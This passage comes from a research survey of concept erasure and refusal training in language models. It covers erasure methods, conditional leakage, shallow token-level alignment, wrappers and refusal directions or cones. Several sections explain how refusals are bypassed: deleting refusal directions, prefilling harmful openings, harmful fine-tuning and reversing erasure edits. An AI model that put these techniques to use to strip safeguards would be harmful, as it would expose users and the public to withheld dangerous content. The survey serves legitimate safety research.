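where $a$ and $a'$ are random members of one class, $b$ and $b'$ are random members of the other, and $k$ is close to 1 for neighbouring points and close to 0 for distant ones. The distance is zero only if the distributions are identical. In the example above, with $\sigma = 1$, $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ is about 0.35 even though the means are equal. The method searches for a projection that brings this distance close to zero. With a single feature, the only projection that does so deletes the feature, and with many features the method still works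 by giving up dimensions, some of which hold other information.

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) introduces a method, Obliviator, that trains a series of small networks, each of which makes the representation a little less dependent on the attribute. It measures dependence with HSIC, the sum of the squared covariances between nonlinear functions of the representation and of the attribute. HSIC is zero only if the representation and the attribute are independent. On the BERT biographies, nonlinear classifiers could still predict gender 8 points above chance after the best earlier methods, or 14 points above if BERT had first been trained to predict professions. Obliviator reduced their accuracy to roughly chance.

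Obliviator greatly reduced profession accuracy, though much of this loss turned out to be avoidable. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, compared several methods at the point where classifiers got gender right about 56% of the time, versus 53.7% for always guessing the more common gender. With Obliviator's representations, profession accuracy was then about 56%, or 61% if Obliviator had used the profession labels during erasure. Their own method kept it at about 74% without using those labels. Akbari and colleagues had also found that the loss depends on the language model, and that it was only mild for DeepSeek's representations when Obliviator could use the labels.

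The newer method is an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder $e$ compresses a representation $x$ and a decoder $d$ tries to rebuild it. Here the decoder also receives the attribute's value $c$:

$$\min_{e,\,d}\ \mathbb{E}\,\big\|x - d(e(x), c)\big\|^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{HSIC}\big(e(x), c\big).$$

The decoder is given $c$ directly, so the code $e(x)$ doesn't need to contain it, and the second term penalises the code for containing it. Simai and colleagues proved that if reconstruction is perfect and the code is exactly independent of the attribute, no method can recover the attribute from the code, and the code keeps as much other information as possible. The proof assumes that the attribute is independent of everything else in the representation, but gender, for example, is seldom independent of profession. Training on a finite sample also achieves neither perfect reconstruction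 nor exact independence. In one result they report for representations from a small LLaMA model, classifiers still got gender right about 63% of the time.

The evidence for nonlinear erasure still comes from testing whether particular classifiers can recover the attribute. Simai and colleagues used classifiers with five hidden layers, trained each one three times and counted the best result, because weaker classifiers would have made the erasure look more complete than it was.

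Someone who knows how the edit works can also try to reverse it. Simai and colleagues tested this on representations of toxic and non-toxic prompts from the language model Qwen2.5-7B. Before any edit, a probe distinguished the two with 86.8% accuracy. MiMiC, an earlier method, shifts and rescales the representations of one group until their mean and covariance match the other group's. Newly trained probes then reached only 71.3%, but they reached 84.9% when they could first apply the inverse of the edit, because an invertible edit destroys no information. One version of the autoencoder edit has no inverse, and probes scored 77.1% on it with or without an attempt to reverse it. This kind of attack matters for open-weight models because anyone who has the weights can study how the safeguard changed them.

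### Correlated attributes

In the same experiment, a prompt's topic alone was enough to predict whether it was toxic with 71.4% accuracy. No eraser could push the accuracy of predicting toxicity much below that level without also destroying information about topic. A better algorithm can't remove this limit when an attribute is associated with something the representation has to keep.

He et al., who proved that linear erasure faces this conflict, distinguish two ways a representation can reveal an attribute. A reader may infer the attribute from the task label alone, as someone might guess a person's gender from their profession. The representation may also contain information about the attribute that the task label doesn't provide, so that it reveals the attribute even among cases with the same label. They call this conditional leakage.

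They measured both on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. In their scenario, a hospital shares vectors computed from the images so that others can train models to detect collapsed lungs. It wants to hide whether the patient had a chest tube, which would reveal past treatment. Tubes appear in 39% of the images with a collapsed lung and 1% of the others. Ranking the images by diagnosis alone therefore places a random image with a tube above a random image without one 88.6% of the time, counting ties as half.

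After LEACE, the vectors still revealed more about the erased attribute than the diagnosis does, although they passed two common checks. A linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser, as LEACE guarantees, and the best attacker on new images scored 0.804, which is less than diagnosis alone gives. An auditor relying on these checks might miss the leak. He and colleagues found it by giving an attacker the diagnosis and scoring it only on pairs of images with the same diagnosis. The attacker reached 0.771, compared with 0.870 before erasure, so most of the conditional leakage remained. LEACE also lowered a linear model's score on the permitted task, detecting collapsed lungs, from 0.907 to 0.731.

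Erasing the difference between tube and no tube separately within each diagnosis brought the score for collapsed lungs back up to 0.865. But the attacker still scored 0.767 because this variant is also linear. On the face photographs, where most attributes were only weakly associated, LEACE left 91% to 97% of the conditional leakage.

Even perfect nonlinear erasure would not remove the conflict. Let $W$ be the diagnosis, $Z$ the presence of a tube and $E$ the edited vector, and let $\pi_z$ be the share of images with $Z = z$ that show a collapsed lung. Suppose that $E$ reveals nothing about $Z$ among images with the same diagnosis. Then

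$$P(E \mid Z = z) = \pi_z\,P(E \mid W = 1) + (1 - \pi_z)\,P(E \mid W = 0).$$

Suppose also that $E$ reveals nothing about $Z$ overall, so that this distribution is the same for $z = 0$ and $z = 1$. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$(\pi_1 - \pi_0)\,\big[P(E \mid W = 1) - P(E \mid W = 0)\big] = 0.$$

In the X-ray data, $\pi_1$ is about 0.88 and $\pi_0$ is about 0.11, so the bracket must be zero, and the vector carries no information about collapsed lungs either. Any vector that is useful for identifying collapsed lungs must therefore reveal information about the tube in one way or the other.

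An attribute can still be recovered after its association with the representation is removed. Let $W$ and $Z$ be two independent fair coin flips, and let $E$ record only whether they match. Someone who knows only $E$ learns nothing about $Z$, but someone who also knows $W$ can work out $Z$ exactly.

Hazardous knowledge probably resembles the X-rays more than the coins, because it overlaps with knowledge that developers want to keep. A model that helps passengers of the imaginary railway has to know what a genuine ticket looks like, which is part of knowing how to forge one. A test that asks only for complete forging instructions could also miss knowledge that the model reveals once a user supplies half the method.

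### From failed readers to safeguards

When one reader fails to recover information, that is evidence only about readers of the same kind, with the same access and background knowledge. A single success is enough to show that the information was there. Besides failed attempts, a claim that a safeguard has removed something therefore needs a proof that covers a whole class of readers, as LEACE has for linear ones, or a reason to believe that the information never got in.

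A person or program usually tests refusal training by sending the model a harmful request and checking whether it answers. A high refusal rate shows only that this method usually fails. Fresh probes, reworded requests, users who supply part of the answer and further training may still recover what the model withholds.

In other ways, refusal training is a poor match for these experiments. Elazar and Goldberg's encoder was trained with a loss term that rewarded it for hiding race, yet race could still be recovered from its representations. Refusal training rewards a model only for what it writes, so finding the harmful answer in its representations wouldn't mean that the training had failed at its own objective. Refusal training should, if anything, make the harmfulness of a request easier to recover, because the model has to tell harmful requests from harmless ones in order to refuse the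 former and answer the latter.

The things to recover are also very different. Gender in these datasets has two values and a clear chance level, and a classifier succeeds by recovering a fraction of one bit. Knowing how to carry out a dangerous procedure involves many facts and the ability to combine them. Detecting some trace of those facts with a probe doesn't show whether the model could write out the procedure correctly. Unlearning is the closer parallel to adversarial training because its objective targets the knowledge itself.

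## The view that refusal is a thin layer over unchanged capabilities

Refusal training puts little pressure on a model to lose its ability to answer harmful requests. A model that can already answer one needs to change only enough to give a different response. Removing the knowledge behind the answer would also make the model worse at harmless requests that draw on it. On this view, gradient descent finds the smallest change that produces refusals and leaves the underlying capabilities intact. Most of the experiments behind this view date from 2023 and 2024 and used models that are now old. Most of the theory meant to explain them is from 2025 and 2026.

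### Wrappers

Nobody has a full list of what a commercial model learned in pretraining, so it is hard to say what later training did to it. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by using small networks whose abilities they had chosen. They used a compiler to set the weights of some networks so that each carried out a known program, and they trained others on strings of letters generated by an artificial grammar.

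In the main experiment, a network learned in pretraining to count how often a given letter appears in a string. The letter was nearly always *a*. Fine-tuning then taught it to count *b*s, using strings that often or always contained exactly one more *b* than *a*. There were two ways to get these right. The network could learn to count *b*s, or it could go on counting *a*s and add one. If $f(x)$ is the number of *a*s in $x$, the second method computes

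$$g(f(x)), \qquad g(n) = n + 1.$$

Jain and colleagues call $g$ a wrapper around the old capability $f$. Networks that had rarely counted *b*s in pretraining learned such a wrapper, and did well only on strings where the shortcut worked. Networks that had counted *b*s more often mostly used their ability to count them instead, provided the shortcut sometimes failed during fine-tuning.

After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, the wrapper was so small that deleting 5 to 15 neurons made a network count *a*s again and worsened its performance on the new task. A linear probe could still read the number of *a*s from the fine-tuned network's representations.

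Retraining gave less dramatic results. Networks that had relied on the shortcut needed about 3,000 steps to count *a*s perfectly again. A control network pretrained to count *b*s needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate to learn to count *a*s. Recovery took only 100 to 1,000 steps in networks whose pretraining had included more counting of *b*s. The deletions are better evidence than the retraining, because removing a dozen neurons is unlikely to teach a network to count.

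There were exceptions at higher learning rates. The probe became less accurate in networks that had used the shortcut, and the compiled networks could change which letters they attended to, though only when the fine-tuning data offered no shortcut. So gentle fine-tuning tends to produce wrappers, but harsher training can change more than that.

A second experiment was closer to refusal training. Jain and colleagues trained small language models to write children's stories with particular features, such as a plot twist, then fine-tuned them in three ways to stop writing twists. Two of the procedures had little effect, leaving a twist in 31% to 69% of stories. The third reduced the share to 12%, the same as for a control model trained without any stories that had a twist. The table shows the results of training the models to write twists again. Both fine-tuned models in the table used the third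 procedure, at different learning rates.

| Retraining steps | 0 | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model 1 | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Fine-tuned model 2 | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Never saw twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The fine-tuned models recovered faster, but the control caught up by the end. Nearly all the percentages in this experiment are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on very few stories. A gap like 44% against 31% could therefore be a difference of two stories. Probes provided separate evidence that information about twists remained, especially after fine-tuning at the lower learning rate.

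### What safety fine-tuning changes

The following year, some of the same researchers studied safety training itself in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024). Whether a request is harmful usually depends on how its words combine. A model should help someone design a bicycle or learn the history of bombs, but not design a bomb. The researchers built an artificial language in which an instruction combines a task with something to perform it on, and only some combinations are unsafe. They fine-tuned small networks to follow safe instructions and to answer unsafe ones with a single "null" token, which stood for a refusal.

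They then compared one layer's weight matrix before safety fine-tuning, $W$, with the same matrix afterwards, $W + \Delta W$. For a representation $a$ entering the layer,

$$(W + \Delta W)\,a = Wa + \Delta W a.$$

For safe instructions, $\Delta W a$ was close to zero, so the layer did almost what it had done before. For unsafe instructions, $\Delta W a$ was much larger and pointed mostly in directions that $W$ could not produce from any input. Jain and colleagues describe this as sending unsafe inputs into the null space of the original weights. Later layers therefore receive a signal that hardly existed before safety training, and can respond to it by refusing. The sum still includes the old output $Wa$, which the new signal barely overwrites because the two point in mostly different directions.

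As a result, representations of safe and unsafe instructions formed separate clusters, which were further apart after stronger training. By the paper's measure, one direction accounted for 62% of the spread in the unsafe cluster, compared with 12% in the safe cluster. Increasing $\Delta W$ after training made models trained with the weakest of the three methods more resistant to jailbreaks (inputs written to get around refusals) without harming performance on safe instructions. Llama-2 and Llama-3 chat models also formed separate clusters for safe and unsafe instructions.

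Successful jailbreaks fit the same account. In the artificial language, jailbreaks succeeded between 31.5% and 97.2% of the time under one training method, depending on their type. Those that worked produced representations similar to those of safe instructions, so $\Delta W$ contributed little and the network processed the instruction as it would have before safety training. One of the three training methods, a form of unlearning that directly lowers the probability of the unwanted answer, produced the same kind of change as the other two.

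Also in 2024, Arditi and colleagues showed that erasing one direction in each of 13 chat models stopped most refusals, and that adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. For a while, this was the most striking evidence that refusal is a small addition to a model that otherwise works as before.

### The first few words

If refusal is a thin layer, a chat model that gets past it should behave like its base model. Qi and colleagues tested this one token at a time. They took 330 harmful requests $x$, each with a harmful answer $h$, and at every position $t$ in the answer compared the two models' probabilities for the next token:

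$$D_t = \sum_v \pi_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, h_{<t})\,\log \frac{\pi_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, h_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, h_{<t})}.$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and $h_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before position $t$. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when each token has the same probability under both models. For Llama-2 and Gemma models with about 7 billion parameters, it was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards.

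The chat models also began nearly all their refusals with the same few words. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the Gemma model began 96.7% with "I am unable". Qi and colleagues then had the base models, which had no safety training, continue replies that began "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. The base models could already continue a refusal, because refusals in ordinary text are rarely followed by the thing refused, so safety training only had to get them to start one.

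The chat models almost never produced harmful content on their own, but they did so more than half the time when an answer already had a harmful opening. Further training on harmful examples changed the first few tokens of the models' replies most, and raised the share of harmful replies from 1.5% to 87.9% within a few training steps.

Newer models show the same pattern. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found that the divergence between the base and chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B fell from about 1.8 at the start of a response to about 0.5 later on. In October 2026, *ShallowDefend* still described the pattern as a known property of current models.

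But even 0.5 per token adds up over an answer. At these rates, ten early tokens would contribute 18 and the next 300 would contribute 150, so most of the total divergence would come later even though the divergence per token is higher at the start. Much of the later divergence may be unrelated to safety, since a chat model differs from its base model in everything it learned after pretraining. Bach and colleagues examined the tokens that the base model still preferred more strongly than the chat model did, and most were punctuation, formatting and common words.

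A chat model that continues a harmful answer still has information that the answer is harmful. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), a linear classifier that read the models' representations at special marker tokens inserted into the text could more easily tell harmful answers from harmless ones the further the answer went. The signal was much weaker at the answer's own tokens, and the models made little use of the evidence of harm during ordinary generation.

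### Why training stops at the opening

The training data may be part of the reason. Preference training shows a model pairs of answers, one marked as better, and raises the probability of the better one relative to the other. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (a different group from the one that measured token depth) cut such answers off at various points and trained models on what remained. They conclude that the signal distinguishing the better answer often lies in its early tokens. If the first line already shows which answer refuses, the rest of the text adds little to that signal.

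Another explanation concerns what the base model already knows about refusals. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate an example refusal, and each token's loss is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model gives to the correct token $y$. The model computes probabilities from a score $z_i$ for every token $i$, and the slope of the loss with respect to these scores is

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_y)}{\partial z_i} = p_i - \mathbf{1}[i = y].$$

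If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.001, the slope of the loss with respect to that token's score is −0.999, which pushes the score up strongly. At a probability of 0.99, the slope is only −0.01. A base model that was about to comply gives the first word of a refusal a low probability, but it gives the rest of the refusal much higher probabilities once that first word is in place.

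Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) prove a formal version of this in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. They assume that, beyond some position, the base model gives every correct token a probability above $1 - \epsilon$. The slope of the next-token probabilities with respect to the weights is then at most $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$ for some constant $C$. If the learning rate is small enough and the slopes involved meet certain bounds, the model's predictions for later tokens stay close to the base model's throughout training. The result covers both supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference training.

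The assumption is stronger than the evidence for it. Lyu and colleagues measured the probabilities that Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B assigned to the tokens in refusals and harmful answers. These rose sharply after the opening, but only to around 0.5 on average. They point out that 0.5 is high for ordinary language, where many different words could come next, and treat the result as support for a weaker version of the assumption. But at a probability of 0.5, training still pushes up the correct token's score with half the maximum force. This mechanism can explain why early tokens change more, but not why later ones would hardly change at all.

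Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, reaches a stricter conclusion for training that scores a whole answer written by the model, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Let $\mathrm{Harm}(y)$ be a score between 0 and 1 for the answer $y$, and let $h_t$ be the harm expected after the first $t$ tokens. Training lowers expected harm while penalising the model for moving away from its base model. Young proves that position $t$ contributes

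$$G_t = \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{Cov}\big(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

to the gradient of expected harm, where the covariance is over possible choices of the token $y_t$. A position matters only if the choice of token there changes how harmful the answer is likely to be.

Suppose a model opens half its replies to a request for forged railway tickets with "Sorry" and half with "Sure". Every "Sorry" leads to a refusal, with harm 0, and every "Sure" leads to full instructions, with harm 1. Expected harm is 0.5 before the first token and either 0 or 1 after it. Later tokens can't change it, so from the second token on, $h_t$ is constant given the earlier tokens. A constant has zero covariance with everything, so these later positions contribute nothing to the gradient. Young calls the point at which harm is settled the harm horizon. Even without a sharp horizon,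 a position contributes little to the gradient when its token barely changes the expected harm.

Young infers that standard objectives can't produce deep alignment, however good the optimisation. This conclusion assumes that the early tokens determine whether a response is harmful. If the model sometimes abandons a harmful answer halfway through, later tokens do affect expected harm and receive a gradient. The theorem also describes which tokens the training signal comes from, but a network uses the same weights at every position, so changes made to improve the first token also affect the hundredth. Young proves that beyond the harm horizon these side effects are uncorrelated with harm. Such side effects could explain why Bach and colleagues found a difference that persists late in the response. This explanation also predicts that a chat model's later tokens will differ from its base model's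 without making it any more likely to return to refusing after a harmful start.

Young proposes penalising the model directly for failing to return to a refusal. Beyond the harm horizon, the model's best response to a penalty of strength $\beta$ is to raise the log-odds of returning to a refusal by $\beta$. If the base model would return at a given token 1% of the time, a penalty of 5 raises this to 60%. This fits with Qi and colleagues' success in training a model on refusals that follow harmful openings.

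Bach and colleagues give a third explanation, that the early tokens of a response influence every later prediction and so receive gradient from many parts of the loss, while later tokens receive it mainly from their own part. They also tested a remedy, which was to lower the scores of tokens that the base model preferred more than the chat model did. This cut the rate of harmful continuations after a harmful opening from 47.5% to 0.2% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Training a similar correction into the weights worked less consistently, reducing the rate from 96.1% to 16.4% in a Qwen3 model but only from 85.9% to 44.3% in a Qwen2.5 model.

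Developers may not need to replace the usual objective. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO with a version that trains in stages. Training in stages raised suppression of unsafe answers between tokens 20 and 100 from 3.3 to 9.0, averaged over three models, and the models held up better when an answer already had a harmful opening. This seems to conflict with Young's claim that better training under standard objectives can't help. One likely reason is that DPO uses fixed answers instead of ones the model has just written, and its loss includes every token of the rejected answer. Either way, shallowness in tokens looks like a consequence of how developers usually train models.

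### Neurons and toxic language

Research on toxic language followed a similar change in behaviour down to single neurons. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO to make GPT-2 medium, a small model that OpenAI had released in 2019, produce less toxic text. They looked at the network's feed-forward blocks, which make up most of each layer. Such a block adds up contributions from its neurons,

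$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = \sigma(k_i \cdot x),$$

where $v_i$ is a fixed vector that neuron $i$ writes, $k_i$ determines which inputs activate it, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. Some of the vectors $v_i$ made swear words and insults more likely. Subtracting one of them from the model's final representation reduced toxicity.

Lee and colleagues found that preference training lowered a model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 but barely changed its weights. The cosine similarity between old and new weights, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, was above 0.99 throughout the network. The toxic vectors were still there, but small changes elsewhere had shifted the model's representations so that they activated the toxic neurons less. The researchers concluded that training had bypassed the capability rather than removed it, and they made the model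 toxic again by reactivating these neurons.

The conclusion about bypassing has held up better than the part about toxic neurons. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, repeated the experiment on GPT-2 and three newer models. In each pre-DPO model, they set the activations of only the 256 most toxic neurons to their post-DPO averages and measured how much of the reduction in toxicity this reproduced. They then did the same with four much larger groups of neurons. The average toxicity scores in the table come from a different classifier than the one Lee and colleagues used.

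| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | Toxic neurons only | Four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The toxic neurons accounted for 24% of the improvement in GPT-2 and only about 3% in Llama. The rest came from slight shifts across the whole network. Between 52% and 58% of neurons moved the representation away from toxicity and the others moved it towards toxicity, leaving a modest net reduction. The neurons that helped fall into four groups, based on whether their vectors point towards or away from toxicity and whether their activations were positive or negative before training. Changing only these groups sometimes worked better than DPO, which isn't surprising, since this leaves out the neurons that pushed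 towards toxicity.

The weights again barely moved, so the correction doesn't suggest that DPO removed anything. But the change was spread across nearly all the neurons and was tiny in each, which counts against the idea that a few components control the behavior.

### Small changes and intact capabilities

Most of these results measure how small a change is: a dozen neurons, one direction, a few tokens, weights with a cosine similarity of 0.99. We can infer little from size alone about what the change did. If a model knows the serial code on the imaginary railway's genuine tickets, changing one digit in its memory of the code could take a far smaller edit than refusal training does, and every forged ticket would then fail. In the toxicity studies, a seemingly negligible change to the weights more than halved GPT-2's toxicity.

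The counting experiment does show an intact capability, because a count is either right or wrong and the right counts came back after a few deletions. But the network needed that capability for its new task, since it counted *a*s to work out the number of *b*s, so we would expect fine-tuning to preserve it. To refuse a request for forged tickets, a model has to recognise what the request is for, but it doesn't need to know the serial code. The story models are a closer match, but their probes tested whether a twist could be detected, which is easier than writing one. Similarly, the ability that refusal training clearly needs to preserve is recognising harm, such as the broad moral comprehension that *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* traces to pretraining.

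Jain and colleagues found in a 2024 study that safety fine-tuning barely changed how their networks handled safe instructions. Dangerous knowledge that harmless requests also draw on would therefore probably survive such training. The finding doesn't show whether knowledge used only for harmful requests would survive too. The old output persists within one layer, which gives the thin-layer view some support, but later layers still have to turn that output into an answer.

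The single-direction result is mainly evidence about what turns refusal on and off. Arditi and colleagues checked replies for typical refusal phrases and had another model judge whether they were harmful. Fluent instructions for forging tickets would have counted as harmful even if they gave the wrong serial code.

Token depth could in principle provide much stronger evidence. If $D_t$ were exactly zero after the opening, the chat model would continue a harmful answer just as its base model would, correct details and mistakes included. We would then know, without checking the answers, that the chat model had kept whatever the base model knew. But the measured divergence in Llama-3.1 is well above zero, so it supports only a weaker claim. A difference in a single digit would also barely affect an average over hundreds of tokens.

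In the toxicity studies, the models clearly kept the capability, but that capability was producing insults, which can't be factually wrong. For hazardous knowledge, the more direct evidence is the experiment in which Łucki, Wei and colleagues recovered much of what a refusal-trained model had withheld. This supports the most important claim of the thin-layer view, that the knowledge was still there, and it would do so even if the refusals had depended on dozens of directions.

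## The view that refusal is more than one direction

Arditi and colleagues found their refusal direction by subtracting one average from another. That method yields only one direction, so it couldn't show whether deleting other directions would also stop refusals. Later researchers looked for other such directions and found them. They consider the single-direction result incomplete, and some add that the depth of refusal depends on the model and how its developer trained it.

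### Cones of directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimisation. A direction counted if it met two conditions. Adding more of it had to make refusals steadily more likely, and deleting it had to make the model answer requests it had refused while barely changing its replies to harmless ones. They then looked for whole regions in which every direction meets both conditions. Given perpendicular directions $b_1, \dots, b_N$, such a region contains every nonzero combination

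$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \geq 0.$$

"The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models" describes concept cones, which are regions formed by combining refusal directions with non-negative coefficients. The coefficients can't be negative because subtracting a refusal direction would work against refusal. The paper reports cones of up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. Directions from cones with more dimensions worked less reliably, especially in the smaller Qwen2.5 models, perhaps because those models' representations have fewer dimensions.

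Deleting the direction found by the search also had smaller side effects than deleting the one found by averaging. Gemma 2 9B's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, fell from 61.1 to 56.7 with the searched direction deleted and to 52.8 with the averaged one deleted. Deleting the averaged direction therefore removes some things that have little to do with refusal.

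A cone doesn't show that a model has several ways of deciding to refuse. Imagine a network that adds two signals, $a$ and $b$, and refuses if the total exceeds 1.5. Both signals are 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones. Deleting a direction at angle $\theta$ between the two axes leaves a harmful request with a total of

$$2 - (\cos\theta + \sin\theta)^2 = 1 - \sin 2\theta,$$

which is never more than 1, so the network complies. Adding enough of any of these directions to a harmless request makes the network refuse. The network therefore has a two-dimensional refusal cone, although it only ever compares one sum with one threshold.

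Wollschläger and colleagues also found that deleting one direction can weaken another in later layers, even when the two are perpendicular. They therefore introduced a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions meet it if deleting either one leaves the representation's cosine similarity to the other unchanged at every layer. They found several such directions, each generally less effective than the one before. In Gemma 2 2B, deleting more of them together stopped more refusals, and four together did better than the averaged direction. This suggests that the directions contribute separately to refusal, though they could still feed a single decision, as the two signals in the imaginary network do.

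### Different kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons other than harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of eleven categories of request. These included hate speech, help with crimes, requests too incomplete to answer, tasks the model can't do and harmless requests that look dangerous. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. The directions for the five categories that most clearly concerned harmful or inappropriate content were more similar, at 0.65 to 0.92. Much of the variety among the directions therefore comes from refusals that have little to do with safety.

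Adding any of the eleven directions had nearly the same effect. At high strength, most of them made all three models tested refuse almost everything, so differences between directions would be hard to see. At an intermediate strength, the share of harmless requests that Gemma refused ranged from 38% to 82%, depending on the direction. Even so, the directions seem to produce a similar tradeoff between wanted and unwanted refusals, and to differ mainly in how strongly each must be added to get the same result. The style of refusal also varied, with one direction producing reminders that the model isn't human and another producing short expressions of confusion.

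Deleting the directions gave a different result. The researchers pooled refused requests from all eleven categories and counted how many the model stopped refusing after each deletion. Deleting one category's direction ended at most 14% of refusals in Gemma and 39% in Llama, but between 1% and 74% in Qwen, depending on the category. Deleting a direction computed from a mixture of all the categories ended 81% in Gemma, 70% in Llama and 87% in Qwen. Joad and colleagues infer that the different kinds of refusal share a common core.

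The imaginary network behaves the same way if its threshold is 0.5 instead of 1.5. Adding enough of either signal then triggers a refusal. Deleting one signal leaves a total of 1, which is still enough to refuse, but deleting the direction halfway between them leaves a total of 0. So if several inputs feed one decision, we would expect to find distinct directions that have the same effect when added, even though deleting any one of them doesn't stop the refusal.

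More direct evidence for a shared core comes from sparse autoencoders, which break a representation into many features, only a few of them active at once. For each category, the researchers listed the 1,000 features most associated with refusal, out of 16,384. Nearly 900 were on all eleven lists. Lists this long may include features that barely respond to refusal, which would inflate the overlap. The deletion results are also hard to reconcile. Deleting the direction for safety refusals stopped most refusals of that kind in a separate test, but changed only 2% of Gemma's refusals in the pooled test.

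Zhong and Li (2026) found in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* that whether a model expresses a refusal also depends on a representation of its persona, which is separate from the directions computed from refused requests.

### Comparing a chat model with its base model

These experiments compare one chat model's representations of different requests. To see what training changed, a researcher can instead give the same request to the chat model and its base model and subtract one representation from the other. Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, showed that the obvious way of doing this is misleading. Chat models normally receive a request inside a template, with markers showing whose turn it is, while base models receive plain text. The difference then combines the effects of training and formatting:

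$$
\begin{aligned}
\Delta_{\text{naive}}(x) &= h_{\text{chat}}(x_{\text{template}}) - h_{\text{base}}(x_{\text{plain}}), \\
\Delta_{\text{matched}}(x) &= h_{\text{chat}}(x_{\text{template}}) - h_{\text{base}}(x_{\text{template}}).
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $h$ is a model's representation of the request $x$. Giving both models the template removes the difference in formatting. Nakamura collected these differences for 200 harmful requests and split them into components, ordered by how much of the change each accounts for. If component $i$ has size $\sigma_i$, the effective rank is the smallest $k$ for which

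$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \sigma_i^2 \geq 0.95 \sum_i \sigma_i^2,$$

or in other words the number of components that hold 95% of the change.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components, formatting not matched | about 46 | about 34 | about 34 |
| Components, formatting matched | 12 | 17 | 16 |
| Components, matched and shared mean removed | 78 | 76 | 80 |
| Refusal rate, no edit | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
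| Refusal rate, main three components erased | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| Refusal rate, three random components erased | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

Matching the formatting cut the number of components by a factor of 2.0 to 3.9, to between 12 and 17, in representations with more than 3,500 dimensions. This count makes the change look very concentrated, but it includes the mean change that all the requests share. When Nakamura subtracted the mean, the count rose to between 76 and 80.

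An example shows how both numbers can be right. Suppose the shared change accounts for 90% of the total, and 20 other directions account for 0.5% each. Reaching 95% takes the shared change and ten of the other directions, or 11 components. Once the shared change is removed, reaching 95% of what remains takes 19. The low count mostly reflects one large change that happens for every request, while the changes that vary between requests are spread over many more directions.

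The shared change isn't specific to safety, because it also occurs for harmless requests. As a result, the largest component of the matched differences had a cosine similarity of only 0.18 to 0.39 to the refusal direction. Nakamura's correction borrows a method from economics called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the average change for harmless requests from each change for a harmful one. Writing $\bar c$ and $\bar b$ for the chat and base models' average representations, the average result is

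$$(\bar c_{\text{harmful}} - \bar b_{\text{harmful}}) - (\bar c_{\text{harmless}} - \bar b_{\text{harmless}}) = (\bar c_{\text{harmful}} - \bar c_{\text{harmless}}) - (\bar b_{\text{harmful}} - \bar b_{\text{harmless}}).$$

The first bracket on the right is the refusal direction, and the second is the base model's existing distinction between the same requests. The correction raised the similarity to 0.77 in Llama, 0.86 in Gemma and 0.50 in Qwen. Some of this similarity follows from the calculation, because the refusal direction is one of the two terms. The lower figure for Qwen could mean that its base model already distinguished the requests in its own way, or that no single direction dominates the change. However, difference-in-differences is unsuitable for counting components, and it raised the count to between about 40 and 60.

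The erasure tests used 100 new harmful requests. Erasing the three main components eliminated refusals in Gemma, nearly halved them in Qwen and reduced them only slightly in Llama, while erasing random components did little in any model. Erasing one component was enough in Gemma, but it took about ten in Qwen. In Llama, erasing five components left more refusals than erasing three, and erasing twenty reduced the refusal rate to 0.10. Llama's second-largest component had almost no effect by itself. How much training changes a component is therefore a poor guide to how much refusal depends on it. Nakamura counted refusals by looking for typical phrases, so these rates don't show whether the models' answers were correct.

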